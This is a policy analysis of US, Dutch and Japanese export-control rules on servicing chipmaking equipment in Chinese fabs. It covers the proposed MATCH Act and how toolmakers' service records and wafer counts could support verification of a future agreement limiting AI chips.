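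Section 744.6 requires American citizens, permanent residents and companies to have a licence to service equipment at such a fab, even if the equipment is entirely foreign. The section exempts individual Americans who work for companies based in certain allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. An American engineer at ASML can therefore repair a scanner at an advanced Chinese fab, but would need a licence to do the same job for a Chinese toolmaker.

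Both sections apply to the building where the advanced production takes place, whereas the Entity List restricts named companies. Under the two sections, Lam may be free to work in one building on a site but not in the next, so it has a legal reason to record exactly where its engineers went.

US rules also forbid anyone from servicing an item they know was exported illegally. Applied Materials would presumably need special permission to maintain the implanters it shipped to SMIC through South Korea. A toolmaker may therefore have the fewest recent records for the machines inspectors most want to check.

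The Dutch rules apply to particular machines rather than particular fabs. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, the Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV scanners to China since 2019 and extended the curbs to the best DUV machines in 2023. The 2023 regulation requires a licence for the listed scanners, for components specially designed for them, and for related software and technology. A year later the government added two older models, including the NXT:1980i. ASML may therefore need a Dutch licence to send a scanner module, a software update or a set of repair instructions to China. The engineer's labour does not count as an export. European rules also exempt the minimum technology necessary to install, run, check or repair a machine that the authorities have approved for export.

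Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. Tokyo Electron needs an individual licence from the economy ministry to ship a listed machine to China. The law that requires this licence also controls related technology.

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has used these requirements to ban servicing. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that both countries let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs, even machines the companies could no longer sell there. ASML and Tokyo Electron can still work in fabs known to make advanced chips, while the US companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA cannot.

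| Toolmaker's home | What triggers the rules | Servicing at advanced Chinese-owned fabs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | What the fab makes, who owns it, and who does the work | Needs a US licence, which officials presume they will refuse |
| Netherlands | The type of machine, and its parts, software and technology | Continues, with Dutch licences for listed items |
| Japan | The type of machine and its technology | Continues, with Japanese licences for listed items |

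The division is less clear in practice, because US rules apply to American-made parts wherever they ship from. ASML's DUV light sources come from Cymer, which is based in San Diego, so a new light-source part could need an American licence even if a Dutch engineer fits it.

#### Foreign-owned fabs in China

The United States treats the large fabs that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have in China more leniently. Until the end of 2025, the companies had standing permission to bring in American tools and parts without a licence for each shipment. BIS then withdrew that permission, but said it intended to license the existing fabs to keep operating, though not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. According to press reports at the time, all three companies received one-year licences for 2026.

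An American engineer can therefore visit Samsung's flash memory fab in Xi'an, but would need a licence to visit Yangtze Memory's advanced lines in Wuhan, and BIS would probably refuse it. To apply its policy for foreign-owned fabs, BIS has to tell whether a fab has expanded, which requires knowing the fab's capacity. The toolmakers' installation records would be an obvious place to look.

### What the MATCH Act would change

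Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the House version of the bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April. Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April.

Both would restrict certain equipment across the whole of China. The original lists include every immersion scanner, cryogenic etchers (which cut deep holes at very low temperatures), and some tools for depositing cobalt and for making vertical connections through a chip. The House later dropped cryogenic etchers. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the ban on immersion lithography as the only country-wide ban left after that amendment.

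Both would also restrict nearly everything that goes to "covered facilities". These include all the fabs of SMIC, CXMT, Yangtze Memory, Hua Hong and Huawei, even those that make older types of chips, as well as the sites of Chinese toolmakers. The restrictions would apply to any foreign item that contains a chip made with American technology, which must include almost every modern tool. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), the sponsors want to cover whole companies because a chipmaker could otherwise buy a tool for an older fab and later move it to an advanced one.

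Officials would have 60 days to list the equipment and facilities. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, and officials could extend that deadline once by up to 90 days. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the Netherlands and Japan would have until 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension.

If an ally did not act in time, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's toolmakers. ASML would then need an American licence to service a scanner at a covered facility, and officials would have to follow a policy of denial. The definition of servicing covers work done "in-person or remote", including repairs, calibration, software updates, training, testing and diagnosing.

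The two original texts differ in ways that would affect how many service records survive.

| Point | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| When the United States steps in | If any allied supplier country lacks the full controls | Country by country, after officials certify that diplomacy has failed and delay would harm national security |
| Servicing that then needs a US licence | All servicing at any covered facility | Servicing, at covered facilities in China, of items under that ally's jurisdiction |
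| Advanced fabs covered | Those in China, except existing foreign-owned ones | Those that belong to Chinese companies |
| Other sites covered | Any that a named company owns or controls, or ever did | Any that a named company owns or operates now |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

Under the House text, Tokyo Electron's visits would still need American licences if Japan complied and the Netherlands did not. Both texts exempt existing foreign-owned fabs from the country-wide controls, but a new Samsung fab in China would not be exempt, and even an existing one could become a covered facility if its owner had a joint development agreement with SMIC.

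#### The bill's status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act on 22 April (The Next Web) by 36 votes to 8 (The Lobby News, *MATCH Act*). In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other bills on China to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

In early December 2026 the MATCH Act was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both chambers had agreed to include it in the final defence package, and that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last necessary consent. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century, and the final text was not yet public.

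Eastland also reports that negotiators had softened the rules on servicing. The bill would no longer ban companies from servicing restricted tools, but they would need American permission. Both original texts were already written as licence requirements, so the change is presumably that officials would no longer have to refuse. If so, the amount of servicing that continues would depend on how BIS used its discretion.

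### Fewer chips and less evidence

Suppose an agreement limits a Chinese fab to 8,000 wafers a month and the fab makes 10,000. ASML services the fab's scanners and gets their counter readings, which inspectors can use to estimate output to within 5%. They can tell that the fab makes at least 9,500 wafers a month, well over the limit.

ASML then has to leave. A year later the scanners break down more often, and output has fallen to 7,500 wafers. The inspectors know only that the fab makes between 4,000, if nobody has maintained the scanners properly, and 10,000, if somebody has. The fab now keeps to the limit, but nobody outside the fab can confirm it.

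This result would suit a government that only wants China to make fewer chips, but it is bad for an agreement because the other parties may assume the worst and increase their own production. The size of the fall is also a guess, since no Chinese fab is known to have run a fleet of scanners without ASML's support.

American export controls have already removed some of the evidence. Inspectors could estimate a fab's output from the edge rings and other parts it wears out. Lam and Applied would normally supply many of the replacements, but they cannot supply China's advanced fabs without a licence. That leaves ASML's scanner counts as the best foreign evidence, and the MATCH Act as introduced would have ended the visits and connections that provide them.

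A scanner could in principle keep sending its counts to ASML after the engineers had left. Receiving the counts is not clearly servicing, although using them to diagnose a fault would be. But fabs leave the connection on because it gets them faster repairs, and without those repairs they would have good reason to disconnect the scanner.

Before leaving, ASML could at least have its engineers record each scanner's serial number, building and lifetime wafer count at its last service. If scanners are serviced every six months, most would come due within the 150 days. Inspectors who arrived years later could subtract the recorded wafer count from the current one. This would give the total number of passes in between, but not their dates.

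### The arguments over the bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee on export controls, argues that China exploits access to American and allied equipment to modernise its military and pursue dominance in AI. Good evidence supports part of this claim. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since late 2023, and reports that SMIC uses its machines to make Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processors. Hua Hong's reported plans for Fab 6 support the sponsors' worry about older fabs.

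The sponsors also have a reasonable answer to the concern about lost evidence. No agreement to limit AI chips exists, and the scanners are printing AI chips today. It would be unwise to give up a real reduction in chip production to protect records for a treaty that may never come. But this argument depends on production actually falling, and there is little public evidence that it would.

American toolmakers have an interest in equal rules. Representative John Moolenaar, a cosponsor, promises a "level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers", according to The Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the same aim. The unequal treatment is well documented, for example at Yangtze Memory, but whether the bill would make American toolmakers better off is less clear. Applied earns a larger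 share of its revenue from China than ASML does, and it could lose sales under the bill too. It would benefit more from being allowed to do what its foreign competitors can than from having everyone restricted equally.

The Dutch government has rejected the bill. Its best argument is that it already licenses ASML's exports and should decide when to tighten the rules, rather than have another country impose a deadline. The bill would also reduce ASML's revenue, and Hindustan Times points out that Chinese sales help fund the research that keeps toolmakers ahead of Chinese rivals. It is unclear how much research ASML would cut. The Dutch position would also keep ASML's engineers in Chinese fabs, where they can see the machines.

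China's commerce ministry said the legislation would "severely disrupt the international economic and trade order", according to The Next Web. The best evidence for this is that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type used in cars and consumer electronics, and could not expand that production without more DUV machines. The ministry's objection is less persuasive because China restricts its own exports of rare earths.

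#### Whether a ban would help a Chinese toolmaker

@lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous lithography engineer who claims 30 years' experience, objects to stopping servicing in *Lithography War* and expects that Shanghai Aishengna would take over ASML's scanners if it happened. The engineer estimates that China has about 350 advanced scanners in operation, worth over $25 billion. After taking them over, Aishengna could copy them part by part. It would also get their stream of data, which the engineer considers more valuable than the hardware because ASML uses it to improve its designs.

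The first half of this prediction is plausible, since Yangtze Memory turned to Chinese suppliers when Lam withdrew. The second half seems to lack public evidence. Nobody has shown that a company could design a competitive scanner from another company's machine data, and the claim is harder to assess because the engineer is anonymous. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues almost the opposite, that continued American and allied servicing speeds up China's work on its own immersion scanners.

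@lithos_graphein says that even the fabs that run the scanners can't see this data. If that is true, it would matter a great deal to inspectors, because a fab would find it much harder to falsify a log it could not read. ASML's record would then be considerably more independent than a copy of the counter on the machine's screen. But if Aishengna took over the fleet, the same data would go to a state-backed Chinese company instead.

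### Licence files as evidence

Export controls also create records. A licence application identifies the item, quantity, value, buyer and intended use. Part 762 of the US regulations requires companies to keep their contracts, invoices, correspondence and notes on controlled transactions for five years, and to give them to BIS on request. The requirement explicitly covers the servicing that section 744.6 restricts.

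Part 762 requires existing records to be kept for five years, but it doesn't require any new measurements. If an engineer never wrote down the wafer count, no one has to find it out. Five years is also rather short. Inspectors checking in 2032 how heavily a fab used its etchers in 2025 could find that the toolmaker had legally destroyed the file.

An export licence is weak evidence of a fab's output because it sets only the maximum that can be shipped. Suppose BIS allows a toolmaker to send a fab 4,000 edge rings over four years. The fab might order 1,000 a year, or 3,000 in the first year and hardly any afterwards, or none. Inspectors would need the customs filings and delivery records to find out which. A refused application can still be informative, because it shows what a fab wanted and when.

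Toolmakers' files on what a fab makes may be more useful than the export licences. Before sending parts, an American toolmaker has to find out whether its customer makes advanced chips, and it would be wise to keep a record of the answer. If a fab told Lam in 2025 that it made only 28-nanometre chips, but later declares under an agreement that it was making 7-nanometre chips at the time, one of the statements is false. If the two statements agree, inspectors learn little, because both came from the fab.

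A company that lies to BIS risks heavy penalties, so the file is more credible where it reports what the toolmaker itself observed. Applied's records of its shipments to SMIC, for example, seem to have been accurate. But foreign inspectors have no right to such files. US law keeps licence information confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Washington might well release a file on a Shanghai fab and withhold one that embarrassed an American company.

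China would have an even bigger problem with a fab in Arizona, because a delivery there from Lam's American warehouse is not an export and needs no licence. China could hope only for Dutch and Japanese export files on the fab's foreign machines.

Licence files also become scarcer as the policy gets stricter. If BIS refused every application to service scanners at SMIC, it would have applications but no visits to learn from. Under the softened MATCH Act, it could approve some visits with conditions, for example that ASML report the serial number and wafer count each time. That could give the US government better information than it has today, since ASML now services the machines under Dutch rules. It would also make ASML's engineers look like American informants, and China might forbid them to report.

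### Whether a wafer count is controlled technology

An international inspectorate would employ people from many countries, so giving it service data could count as an export. The US regulations define technology as information necessary for developing, producing, using, operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing an item. European law has a similar but shorter definition. A company can release technology by sending a file, explaining it aloud, or letting a foreigner inspect a machine in a way that reveals it.

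Building or repairing a scanner does not require knowing, for example, that one exposed 90,000 wafers in March. Counts and dates therefore seem to fall outside the definition, although BIS would have to confirm this.

| Information | Likely treatment under US rules |
|---|---|
| Serial number, location and date of a visit | Not technology |
| Wafer or pulse count | Not technology |
| Number of parts delivered | Not technology |
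| Expected life of a part | Uncertain, since engineers use it to plan maintenance |
| Fault log | Depends on how much it reveals about the machine's workings |
| Repair or calibration procedure | Technology |
| Etching recipe | Technology |

Inspectors who estimate output from parts need to know the parts' expected life as well as their number. US export controls don't cover published information, so inspectors could use a figure the toolmaker has already published, such as Cymer's service interval for its lasers. An unpublished figure may be controlled. In that case, the toolmaker could estimate the number of wafers itself and give inspectors only the result, but they would have to trust its calculation.

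The monthly fingerprints of sealed records should not raise export-control problems, since nobody can recover technology from them, but opening the full files could. If a Chinese auditor read Applied's repair procedures in California, US rules would treat this as an export to China even though no document left the building.

US regulations already contain a good precedent, a licence exception for the IAEA's safeguards work and for international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An agreement on AI chips could add its own inspectorate to that exception, with limits on what inspectors may keep and whom they may show it to. The Netherlands and Japan would need to grant equivalent permissions. These exceptions would cover only export controls, so the confidentiality duties in the service contracts would still apply.

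### Inspection visits without repairs

Governments that refused to let ASML maintain Chinese scanners might still want them inspected. An engineer and an inspector could visit together to read each scanner's serial number and lifetime counters, copy its log, and measure the wear on a few parts, without installing, adjusting or updating anything.

Visiting each of 350 scanners four times a year would require only about 13 full-time staff, plus travel, if each visit took two people one day. The 1,400 visits would take 2,800 working days, and each person would work 220 days a year.

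The MATCH Act as introduced would hinder verification visits, because its definition of servicing includes testing and diagnosing. Reading a serial number is neither, and an inspector who is not an engineer could do it without help. Running a test exposure to check that the wafer counter works would almost certainly count as servicing. An ASML specialist's examination of a fault log might also count, even if it were done for an inspectorate. Congress could fix this by exempting verification visits in the law that implements the agreement. That would be safer than asking BIS for licences, particularly if the policy of denial remained.

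The exemption would need to deal with advice as well as spare parts. An experienced engineer may see within minutes why a scanner is misaligned, and a hint to the staff could help the fab as much as a new module. A fixed script would help by limiting the engineer to the listed steps. The engineer would speak to the fab only through the inspector and enter the readings directly into the sealed record.

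Getting the fab to cooperate would be harder. A fab welcomes a repair engineer because a stopped scanner costs it money, but an inspection-only visit interrupts production and gives it nothing in return. The fab could delay the visit, claim the counter was broken, or let a local company replace the electronics that store the count. ASML would also know less about the machine each year as other people modified it.

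Governments could instead offer limited maintenance in return for complete data. ASML would keep the existing scanners running but supply no upgrades, and its licence to service a fab would lapse if the logs had gaps or inspectors could not get in. American policy on Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese fabs already allows operation but not expansion. SMIC would have more reason to accept these terms than inspections alone, because it would lose the repairs if it refused. The terms would appeal much less to the MATCH Act's sponsors, since the same repairs would keep SMIC's scanners making AI chips.
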